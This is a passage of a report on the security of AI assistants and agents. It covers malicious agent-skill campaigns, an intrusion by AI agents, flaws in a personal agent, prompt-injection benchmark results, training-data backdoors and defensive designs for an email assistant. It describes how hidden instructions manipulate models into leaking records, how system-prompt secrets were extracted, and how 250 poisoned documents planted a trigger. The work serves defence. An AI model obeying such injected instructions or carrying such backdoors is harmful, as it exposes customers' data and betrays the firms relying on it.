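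Growth also made the weakness harder to manage. OpenClaw's developers admitted that there were too many submissions to review in time, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). Of the skills that Xiong and Zhang found in June, 26,229 dated from March, or about 5,900 a week. A team able to review 500 a week would have covered about 8% of them. Growth can therefore help attackers by outpacing review, as well as by making the target bigger. A registry's owner can plan for this by limiting new submissions to the number that reviewers can handle.

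### How many skills were malicious?

To test whether attacks kept pace with growth, one would compare the share of malicious skills in January with the share in June. If it had stayed at 12%, the June registry would have contained about 7,800 malicious skills. By June, three automated scanners were checking ClawHub: one based on a language model, one that analyses the files without running them, and VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security products. All three had given a usable result for 61,990 skills. From the results that Xiong and Zhang report, one can choose almost any answer:

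| Way of counting | Number of skills |
|---|---|
| The language-model scanner labels it malicious | 1 |
| VirusTotal labels it malicious | 210 |
| All three scanners flag it as suspicious or worse | 446 |
| At least one scanner flags it as suspicious or worse | 24,148 |

To find out which scanner to believe, Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers examine 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner flagged an estimated 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst flagged 22%. The reviewers also thought that about 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged needed a closer look. Needing a closer look is a much broader category than being malicious. The 180 skills came from a pool of only 276 with complete enough records, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

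Even the early estimates of the malicious share of agent skills disagreed. The security company Bitdefender put it at about 17% of the skills it analysed, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives 36.8%. The figures differ too much for a reader to treat them as measurements of the same thing.

OpenClaw changed the detection method too. It began scanning with VirusTotal only after the first wave of malicious skills, and presumably removed many of those it found. So the fall in the share of malicious skills, from Koi's 12% to VirusTotal's 0.3%, could reflect a real improvement, a less sensitive test or both. It does not support the idea that attacks rose in proportion to the registry's size.

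Attackers stayed after growth slowed. New listings peaked in March, but *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills in late June, including two that steal data from Macs. Criminals may care about how many people already use a product, and a slowdown in new listings doesn't remove existing users. They may also have been reusing malware they had already written.

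### Attackers who wait for an audience

The clearest sign that criminals consider user numbers comes from another registry, the cloud company Vercel's skills.sh. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a campaign there that the security company Zenity Labs had uncovered. Attackers published harmless copies of existing skills, then added instructions to steal passwords and keys once the copies had a good number of downloads.

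Waiting is risky because the registry might remove a lookalike before it earns anything, but the attackers evidently thought a larger audience was worth the delay. The attack came after the skill had become popular, as the break-even argument predicts. However, the attackers were waiting for installs of their own skill, so the campaign doesn't show whether they would have ignored a registry half the size.

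Zenity attributed 1.7 million installs to one family of skills, but the number of victims is unknown. TechRadar makes clear that the figure counts installs rather than people. One developer may install a skill on several machines, and the ClawHavoc attackers showed that download counts can be faked.

ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the company AIR Security found 487 public code repositories carrying one attacker's malware on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks, meaning copies of other repositories, so only 74 were originals. The attacker had been imitating popular coding skills since July. One malicious skill was still on skills.sh with a pass from three separate security audits, so a registry's own figures could have missed it.

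### When user numbers explain little

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for sales, human resources and IT. Cathedral said the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems, but said the agents never reached customers' conversations, its source code or its models' parameters.

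The number of people who use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had almost nothing to do with how the agents got in, because a firm with ten customers may run the same personnel software with the same flaw. User growth could have contributed indirectly, since growing companies usually hire more people and buy more software, but so do large companies with no AI product.

Anthropic's fame probably helps explain why Cathedral chose it, because breaking into a leading AI company is excellent advertising for a startup like Cathedral. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company only months before. Investors already valued it at $1.4 billion, and at least three federal agencies had contracts with it, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*.

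Both companies chose facts that suited them. Anthropic said Cathedral spent days trying to get into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's. If so, "under 12 hours" covers only the route that worked. Anthropic also said it noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and shut off access the same day. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the intrusion look small, but if its account of the failed attempts is true, it is useful to other firms because it suggests that the suppliers were the weaker point.

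A capable model with few users can also attract attackers. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs, which compete with it, of copying Claude's abilities through 16 million coordinated exchanges. A rival lab would have the same reason to copy an equally good model with a tenth of the users. This case could count as 16 million attacks or three, so the total again depends on what counts as one attack.

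### Muse

Personal agents make the question harder because they gain users and access to those users' accounts at the same time. Meta's Muse had 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, in September 2026. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes a flaw in the agent's Mac app that the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed on 21 September. Malware already running on a Mac could change a hidden setting, capture the token that controls the agent, and give Muse orders. Wardle used this to get the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day.

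On 27 September, Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) reported that another researcher had disclosed a flaw to Meta through its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws. The flaw could have exposed a user's virtual machine, the separate simulated computer on which the agent works. In November, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a chain of flaws that a single malicious web page could trigger.

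These findings all came from researchers, so they are evidence that popular products attract people who look for flaws, but not that criminals had begun to attack Muse.

The web page flaw is more worrying because an attacker could use one page to target any Muse user's agent that visits it, so the number of potential victims grows with the number of users. Wardle's flaw threatens only people whose Macs are already infected, and the attacker still has to infect each Mac.

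### Better detection, stronger attackers and wider access

Much of the apparent rise in attacks on popular AI products probably comes from increased detection and reporting. Wiz's discovery, the Muse disclosures and Cathedral's test would all appear in a list of AI security incidents, but in each case the people who got in were looking for problems to report. Providers should welcome such findings, but including them in a graph of incidents against user numbers would make growth look more dangerous than it is.

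Attackers are also becoming more capable. Chowdhary notes that Anthropic said in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool against roughly 30 organisations, and Cathedral's agents are another example. More capable attackers could increase the number of attacks on a product even if its user numbers stayed the same, so any comparison between 2024 and 2026 is hard to interpret. This is a much weaker explanation for the January attacks on DeepSeek, because attackers as a group don't become many times more skilled in a week. A sudden surge in users is therefore better evidence of how user numbers affect attacks than a trend over several years, provided that the same people count attacks in the same way before and after the surge.

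Wider permissions are the hardest factor to separate from growth. Xiong and Zhang found that 85% of the ClawHub skills they could read mentioned at least one privileged ability, such as running commands or using the network. OpenClaw runs skills with the agent's full access to the computer, according to *SoK*, so one malicious skill can steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

Meta could separate the effect of account access from that of user growth by comparing attacks on Muse users who have linked their email or other accounts with attacks on users who haven't, using the same detector over the same months. If attacks concentrate on the first group, access matters more than the number of users. Comparing Muse with a rival agent such as OpenAI's Dots would also help, if the same researchers spent the same number of days on each.

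Until someone runs such tests, the best-supported advice is to review security before expected publicity, because a review triggered by user numbers can come too late for a product that suddenly becomes famous. NSFOCUS recorded a flood against DeepSeek's chat service on the day R1 came out, and Wardle published the Muse flaw within two weeks of launch. If a television programme is about to feature the appliance firm's assistant, the firm should review it before the broadcast, even if customer numbers have not yet risen.

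## Security trade-offs in choosing a model

A security review of the assistant has to include the model inside it, because some models are much easier to manipulate than others. In *FrontierBreach*, a test of 22 models by the security company PromptArmor, attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against the most resistant model and 91.4% of the time against the least resistant. The choice of model also determines who sees customers' emails, who can practise attacks in private and who repairs the model when someone finds a flaw.

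### What makes one model safer than another

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners list complexity as their first criterion, which covers a model's architecture and number of parameters. These determine what the NCSC calls capacity, the complexity of the patterns that a model can express. A model with too little capacity performs badly, while one with too much for its training data may perform well in ordinary use but be easier to exploit, partly because it is more likely to memorise that data. For example, such a model can store a customer's phone number instead of learning how the firm usually replies.

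Excess capacity can also leave more inputs for which nobody knows what the model will do. Suppose a mail sorter considers ten yes-or-no features of each email, such as whether it has an attachment. These features have 1,024 possible combinations, and 5,000 training emails might cover most of the common ones. With 30 features there are over a billion combinations, so the same emails cover almost none. The sorter's output for the rest depends on chance details of its training, and a fraudster can try emails with unusual combinations until one gets through.

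A large parameter file is also a good place to hide malware, because changing the last digits of millions of parameters has little effect on the model's output. The malware still needs another program to extract and run it.

Memorisation is a particular concern when the appliance firm fine-tunes a large language model. The model's size may suit the huge amount of text it was originally trained on, but it is enormous compared with the firm's few thousand old emails. The firm can reduce memorisation with regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting individual examples too closely, or with privacy techniques that limit how much any one email can affect the fine-tuned model. The NCSC also suggests pruning, which removes unnecessary parameters after training, but warns that pruning can harm performance and that most experience with it is academic.

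Interpretability helps a team notice when a model is behaving strangely, predict what it will do with unfamiliar inputs, and decide where it needs outside controls. If the mail sorter is a decision tree, which applies a series of simple tests, a developer can see that it marked a fake invoice as genuine because of one phrase. A language model can generate an explanation of its answer, but the explanation may not describe what happened inside the model. Simple models are also easier for attackers to understand, so a fraudster who obtains the decision tree can see exactly how to get past it.

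If the training data is sensitive, the model may repeat it. Old data may teach the assistant a returns policy the firm abandoned years ago. If hardly any of the emails are in Polish, the sorter will probably be unreliable with Polish customers. A firm can seldom check any of this for a model that somebody else trained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. A reader can tell from this what kinds of source Anthropic used, but not whether they included a particular poisoned web page.

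The NCSC recommends that teams judge whether a model fits the task by working up from simple, interpretable techniques and testing several kinds of model on their own data. A team that starts with the newest language model may never find out that a simpler model would have been enough.

Buyers easily overlook the security risk of functions they don't need, because a general-purpose model includes them at no extra charge. The UK government gives image input as an example. An attacker can write instructions in an image, or alter its pixels by tiny amounts until the model responds as the attacker wants. Text doesn't allow such fine changes, because it can be altered only by whole characters. If the appliance firm needs only text, it can choose a text-only model or remove images before they reach the model.

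### Four options for the email assistant

The appliance firm could train a simple classifier, call a leading model through its developer's API, download an open-weight model, or keep fine-tuning a model.

| Option | Who sees the emails | Who can study the model offline | Who repairs it | What happens when it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | The firm | The firm, and anyone who steals or copies it | The firm | The firm chooses the date and tests it first |
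| Hosted frontier model | The firm and the supplier | The supplier | The supplier | The assistant may behave differently without any action by the firm |
| Downloaded open-weight model | The firm, if it uses its own computers | Anyone | The firm, by installing a new version or training its own fix | Nothing changes until the firm installs something |
| Fine-tuned model | The same people as for its parent, who may also see the training emails | Anyone, if the parent is open; otherwise mainly the supplier | The developer repairs the parent, then the firm fine-tunes again | The firm has a new model to test |

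A classifier can sort emails and select from answers that staff have written in advance, but it can't write a reply. A hidden instruction can't make it search for customer 20417, because it can only output a label. At most, an attacker can make it choose the wrong label. That is a strong advantage for routine questions, but a customer whose mixer caught fire needs a reply written for their case.

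The supplier of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, but it can also change or withdraw the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that another model, Opus 4.8, would answer questions on some topics. It expected this to happen in under 5% of sessions on average. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access three days after the launch, following a US government export-control directive. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that Fable 5 had returned with a new filter, which blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the export controls in over 99% of cases.

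A firm that depended on Fable 5 would have received the repair without doing any work, but would have needed another model for more than two weeks. The UK National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to be ready to switch critical systems to an alternative. The appliance firm could meet that standard cheaply by having employees write the replies themselves, if it still has enough staff to do so.

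Once the firm has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it, but the firm has to follow news about its flaws and install new versions itself. If the firm runs the model on a rented server, it still controls updates but has to trust the server's owner with the emails.

Fine-tuning adds work to either arrangement, because the firm has to run the tests again on the retrained model. The NCSC warns that a retrained model can lose correct behaviour it used to have, and that its results may differ most near the limits of what the original model could do. Hostile emails often fall near those limits, so the original model's good test results are weak evidence about the firm's own version.

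This firm might do well to use a classifier for routine questions and a hosted language model for complaints. The supplier would then receive fewer emails, and the language model would process less text from strangers.

### Why an attack on one model can work on its relatives

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can practise on it without anyone noticing. Because the attacker has every parameter, a program can calculate how small changes to an email would affect the model's output, keep the changes that help, and repeat this thousands of times. Against a hosted model, the attacker would have to send each version to the supplier, pay for it, and risk being noticed in the logs.

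Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's parameters and usually changes them only slightly, so the new model still processes most inputs much as its parent does. An email that manipulates the parent therefore has a fair chance of manipulating the fine-tuned version too. If 1,000 firms fine-tune the same open model, an attacker can perfect one email in private and send it to each firm once, and no firm would see the thousands of failed versions that might have warned it.

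The NCSC says the same risk applies to firms that build on a hosted model, since an attack designed for the base model may work on what they have made from it. However, the attack is harder to develop.

Attacks can also transfer between unrelated models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models. Some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 behaviours tested and on several families of models. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), attacks also worked on two models that were not included in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

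The appliance firm should therefore not rely on keeping its parent model secret. Secrecy makes it harder to prepare an attack that exploits one model's peculiarities, but it probably does little against wording that works on many models. A hosted model doesn't solve this either, although attackers would find it harder to practise on one in private.

### Unsafe files and poisoned data

A downloaded model file can run hidden code because some file formats store a model as instructions for rebuilding it in the computer's memory, and an attacker can add an instruction that runs another program. The NCSC notes that attackers can also exploit the compiler, the software that prepares a model to run on particular hardware.

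A scanner that looks for harmful code won't detect harmful parameters. The NCSC describes researchers who altered a language model to produce false answers, then uploaded it to a public model library disguised as a clean version of a popular one. The firm can detect such a substitution by comparing cryptographic hashes, short strings calculated from a file's contents that change if the file is altered. The UK government's Code requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they share. If the hashes match, the firm has the file the developer released, but the developer may have trained the model on poisoned data.

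In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that just 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, yet needed about the same number of poisoned documents. This suggests that larger datasets may not offer protection, because an attacker may not need to control a fixed share of the data.

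The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when they read a particular phrase. Making a model leak customer records on command may be harder. The researchers also did not test models as large as today's leading ones. Still, one person could write the 250 documents, so a supplier can't dismiss the risk by pointing to the trillions of words in its training data.

Adding clean data to a fine-tuning set may not help either. Clean examples that contrast with the poisoned ones could even strengthen a backdoor by teaching the model when to misbehave and when to act normally. If so, the appliance firm could train a model on a suspicious batch of emails alone, see nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing in clean emails. The firm needs to test the model it will use, and even then it may miss the backdoor if it doesn't guess the trigger phrase.

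Because developers often discover poisoning only after training, if at all, the UK government requires them to document where their public training data came from. It recommends recording each web address and the date of collection. These records let a developer check whether it used a page that is later reported as poisoned, though they can't prevent poisoning.

### Training a model to resist attacks

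Developers can harden a model by training it to respond correctly to attacks. In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write malicious instructions and placed them in different parts of a model's input, including the user's request and outside data. Each training example also contained a written analysis listing every instruction, whether it conflicted with the system prompt, and whether to follow it. The researchers included examples without attacks so that the models wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

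They trained four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in this way. On average, the models resisted 92.5% of attempts to change their behaviour, 98.0% of attempts to obtain private information and 90.9% of attempts to get harmful content. The researchers found no loss of quality in ordinary answers.

This is encouraging for a firm that wants to run a small model on its own computers. But 7.5% of the attempts to change the model's behaviour still worked, and the test used seven established types of attack, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Someone who studied the hardened model could probably find a more effective attack. The training also teaches a model to look for conflicts with its system prompt, so it may not help against a request like "please send my invoice to this new address", which doesn't conflict with the appliance firm's prompt even if an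 attacker wrote it.

In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI describes automating the search for new attacks by training a model to attack its other models, so that it can find and fix weaknesses before release. It says its latest models score so highly on the commonly used tests that the tests can no longer measure improvement. A buyer who compares current models on an old test may therefore see several near-perfect scores and learn very little.

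A customer can train an open-weight model to resist attacks but relies on the supplier to harden a hosted one, so the supplier's test results matter more when choosing a hosted model.

### How current models compare

PromptArmor took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks based on methods it had seen in its own security research. These are some of its results:

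| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
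| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | 72.9% | ±6.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The gaps between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 could easily be. PromptArmor sells AI security and advertises the test as unusually good at defeating leading models, so attacks probably succeed more often in the test than they would if ordinary criminals targeted the appliance firm.

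The full results also give reason not to choose a model by its country of origin. The 14 American models had an average rate of 29% and the eight Chinese models 41%, but the American rates ranged from 2.4% to 91.4% and included the two worst in the test. The Chinese rates were all between 30% and 52%. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported a larger difference in September 2025. It found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. That evaluation predates every model in the table.

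The same model can get very different scores in different tests. In PromptArmor's test, 10.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites two lower figures from Anthropic's system card. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with browser agents, and attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time in a test by the security company Gray Swan. The browser result applies to Anthropic's own software, which may have protections that a customer's software lacks. That result is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, if the 129 scenarios were independent trials.

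A model's resistance also depends on the type of attack. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injections but 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). At those rates, about 0.1 of every 1,000 direct attacks would succeed, compared with about 29 of every 1,000 indirect attacks. The appliance firm should use the indirect figure, since strangers reach its assistant by email.

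Public competitions are a useful check on developers' own tests because the attackers adapt to the models and have a reason to win. He and Zharmagambetov report 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But these averages include attempts by beginners, so they understate what an expert could do. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single "very strong" attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark, about nine times the competition rate.

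With ten attempts, the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose to 33.6%, and with 100 it reached 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures would be 38% and 99%. The much lower result for 100 attempts suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others. An attacker can send the appliance firm ten emails almost as easily as one, so the firm would underestimate its risk if it based its decision on the success rate for a single attempt.

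Results also depend on what the model is connected to. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An email assistant works in neither of these settings, so the firm cannot use either result to predict how its own assistant would perform.

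### Do more capable models resist better?

In PromptArmor's test, newer and more capable models usually did better than their predecessors. OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% with GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's fell from 91.4% with Grok 4.5 to 33.3% with Grok 4.7. Developers have been working on both capability and defences against prompt injection, so the test doesn't show which of the two lowered the rates.

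Models whose resistance to prompt injection does not match their overall capability are more informative. Anthropic described Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5, but reported that its largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection. Opus 5 also tied in resistance with Fable 5.2, a later model in the more capable Fable line. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar improvement in the low-cost Claude Haiku 5.5. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro did considerably worse than Kimi K3.

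Greater capability could make a model either more or less resistant to attack. A more capable model may be better at noticing that an instruction in a complaint has nothing to do with the complaint. But it can also follow instructions that a weaker model wouldn't understand, such as ones in code, and can do more damage once an attacker controls it. On present evidence, a developer's efforts to train for resistance seem to matter more than capability alone.

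Progress is also uneven among one company's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on an outside test of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but also discloses that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that this weakness concerns text that users paste in themselves.

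This would matter at the appliance firm whenever an employee copied a customer's email into the request box, because the model could treat the customer's words as the employee's. A firm that upgraded for the better headline results might make its assistant less safe unless it also changed how employees enter emails. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, includes pasted text among the differences from Opus 5, so someone at the firm should read it before any upgrade.

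### When a less capable model is the better choice

Suppose the appliance firm has narrowed its choice to two models. Model A completes 90% of tasks and yields to 5% of attacks. Model B completes 84% and yields to 1%. The number of attacks makes a large difference to how many compromises the firm avoids by choosing B:

| Attacks a month | Compromises with A | Compromises with B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
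| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 40 |

To choose between them, the firm also has to put a value on the tasks that B fails to complete. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 emails a month and each usable draft saves 50p of an employee's time. Model A produces 600 more usable drafts, worth £300. If the search tool can return only one customer's record, each compromise costs about £10, as in the firm's earlier estimate. With 10 attacks a month, B prevents £4 of damage, so A is clearly better. With 1,000 attacks, B prevents £400 of damage and is better by £100. The two models are equally good at 750 attacks a month:

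break-even attacks = value of extra tasks ÷ (difference in attack success × damage per success)

The choice of model depends heavily on how much damage one compromise does. If one compromise exposes all 5,000 customers and costs £50,000, the break-even point falls from 750 attacks a month to 0.15, or about one attack every seven months. Almost any firm should then choose B. Restricting the search tool therefore both reduces losses and lets the firm safely use the more capable model for longer.

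Attack volume may change after the firm chooses a model. If the firm receives 100 attacks a month at launch and the number doubles every six months, the volume will pass 750 a month after about 17 months. The firm could start with A and plan to switch to B, or to a newer model, before then. If switching would mean repeating the fine-tuning and testing, the firm might do better to start with B. The volume could also depend on which model the firm chooses, since criminals who find that an attack works five times as often on A have more reason to keep trying.

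The firm needs reasonable estimates of the 5% and 1% attack success rates before any of this is useful, and its existing set of 20 hostile emails is too small to provide them. Model A would resist all 20 about 36% of the time, and Model B about 82% of the time, so a perfect score wouldn't distinguish them. With 300 varied emails, the firm could expect about 15 successes against A and three against B. It should write some of these emails itself, in the style of its real customers, because a developer may already have trained its model on the published attacks.

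## Limiting the damage a manipulated model can do

At 1,000 attacks a month, even the more resistant of the appliance firm's two candidate models would follow the instructions in about ten hostile emails, and the firm can't know in advance which ones. The rest of the system therefore has to limit what the assistant can do once an attacker controls its output.

### Why assume the model will fail?

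David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre concludes from the comparison with SQL injection that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whose authority a request carries, but language models have no reliable way to make that check, so he calls them "inherently confusable". He advises designers to imagine that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If the worst the attacker could do would be intolerable, a language model may be the wrong choice. He also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

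All 13 leading models sometimes failed in the public competition, which also suggests that no model resists every attack. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested whether safeguards around a model change this. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and built an automated attacker that learned from the chatbot's replies as it tried to extract them. Every safeguard that relied on a model, such as rules against revealing credentials or labels that marked the user's text as data, broke within 300 rounds of ten attacks each. None had failed completely after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them look more secure than they were.

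The researchers recorded no leaks in 500 rounds with an output filter, ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. However, they counted a leak only if the reply exactly reproduced a secret, the chatbot's name or a run of the prompt's words, so a reply that spelled a secret backwards would have passed the filter and gone uncounted. The failures of the other safeguards are more reliable evidence than this result, because the scoring could miss leaks but would rarely count one that hadn't happened. The main tests used one 2025 model with its own safety filters off, and several of the researchers work for a company that sells this kind of testing.

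A future model might resist far more, but restricting the search tool would still limit the damage from accidents.

### Measures for the email assistant

In the leak traced earlier, a hidden instruction made the model request customer 20417's record and write her address into a draft, which an employee sent. Each of these measures acts at a different point:

| Measure | Where it interrupts the leak | What it costs |
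|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The search tool won't open another customer's record | Customers who write from a second address need an employee's help |
| Separating untrusted text | The component that can search never reads the email | More software, and a plan that can't adapt to the email |
| Fixed rules on where data may go | The software blocks a draft that contains someone else's address | It also blocks some legitimate replies |
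| Confirmation by a person | An employee rejects the draft | Time and attention for every draft |
| Safe default settings | The search is narrow and outside images stay off from the first day | Someone has to justify and make each change |
| Rate limits | They don't stop the first leak, but they limit repeats | Genuine customers wait when mail surges |
| Opt-in for risky functions | The function is off when the hostile email arrives | A delay whenever someone needs it |

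Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs. For the search tool, the firm's software, not the model, should identify the customer from the email's sender and pass that identity to the tool. If the model supplies the customer number, a hidden instruction can control which number it supplies. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, a model reading a stranger's email can't search the firm's records, because the stranger can't. If the input mixes emails from two people, the safest interpretation is that the model may do only what both are allowed to do.

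The rules on data are also ordinary code, so clever wording doesn't affect them. The software can be set to send replies only to the address the email came from, and to check that any postal address in a draft belongs to that customer. The postal address check would block a reply confirming that a replacement mixer will go to the customer's sister. A rule that looks for exact text can also miss an address written differently, so it is safer to keep other people's records out of the model's input.

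Safe defaults should also cover failures. If the software can't match a sender to a customer, for example, the search should return nothing. When a supervisor needs a second record for a case, the firm can let her opt in for that case only and end the access after an hour, so that the exception doesn't become the new default.

Rate limits are most useful when the other measures are weak. At £10 a record, a limit of five searches per email caps the loss from one successful email at £50, even if the tool can open every record. A limit on emails from each sender slows repeated attempts, though an attacker can use many addresses. But a product recall could push genuine mail past the limit on the day customers most need answers. David C also suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the early failures may reveal it.

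### Approving by habit

Confirmation, in which a person checks every draft before it is sent, works badly when attacks are rare. If the firm receives 10,000 emails a month, 100 of them are attacks and 5% of those succeed, one draft in 2,000 is harmful. An employee who handles 200 drafts a day will see a harmful one about every ten working days. In between, the employee will be right to approve roughly 2,000 drafts in a row, and skimming will save time on each.

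*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that people may approve unsafe actions when they are tired or overloaded, and may stop reading approval requests they find annoying. It cites research on mental fatigue and phone privacy notices, so the size of the effect for AI agents is uncertain. Careful employees can also miss an attack, because an attacker can hide data in characters that the screen doesn't display.

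The firm would do better to ask employees rarely, and about something they can judge. If the software flags only drafts whose address or refund doesn't match the sender's record, an employee might get two questions a day instead of 200. A prompt that says "This reply contains another customer's address" is much better than one that says "Approve?". The firm's software should write the prompt from the action itself, because a manipulated model could describe a leak as a routine reply. For some actions, a delay is better than a question. If refunds wait an hour before they go out, an employee can cancel a suspicious one without approving all the others.

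### Six patterns for agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They describe six ways to enforce this and use ten case studies to discuss the trade-offs, which they do not measure.

In the action-selector pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. The firm's assistant might send a tracking link or a returns form, or pass the email to an employee. A hidden instruction could make it choose the wrong action, but that would do little harm. However, like a simple classifier, the assistant couldn't write a reply to an unusual complaint.

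In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send one email. Text planted in the calendar can change what the email contains, but it can't add another action. An agent restricted in this way cannot handle tasks in which the next step depends on what it finds.

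This can work for the appliance firm even though the request is in the customer's email. The trusted instruction is the employee's click on "draft a reply", and nearly every reply takes the same steps. The assistant looks up the sender, finds the relevant policy, writes a draft and saves it.

The map-reduce pattern suits large numbers of documents. A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and another component combines the answers. The firm could use it to count emails complaining about a mixer, and a hostile email could falsify only its own answer. However, each copy reads only one email, so it can't compare emails with each other.

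*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under labels, so the privileged model can have the contents of "reply 1" inserted into a draft without seeing them. Text in an email, for example, therefore can't change the privileged model's plan. The code-then-execute pattern extends this by having the privileged model write a short program, which can include conditions and loops.

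Context minimisation removes text from the model's context once it has served its purpose. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's message and writes its answer from the results. Anything in the message that the query left out can't affect the answer.

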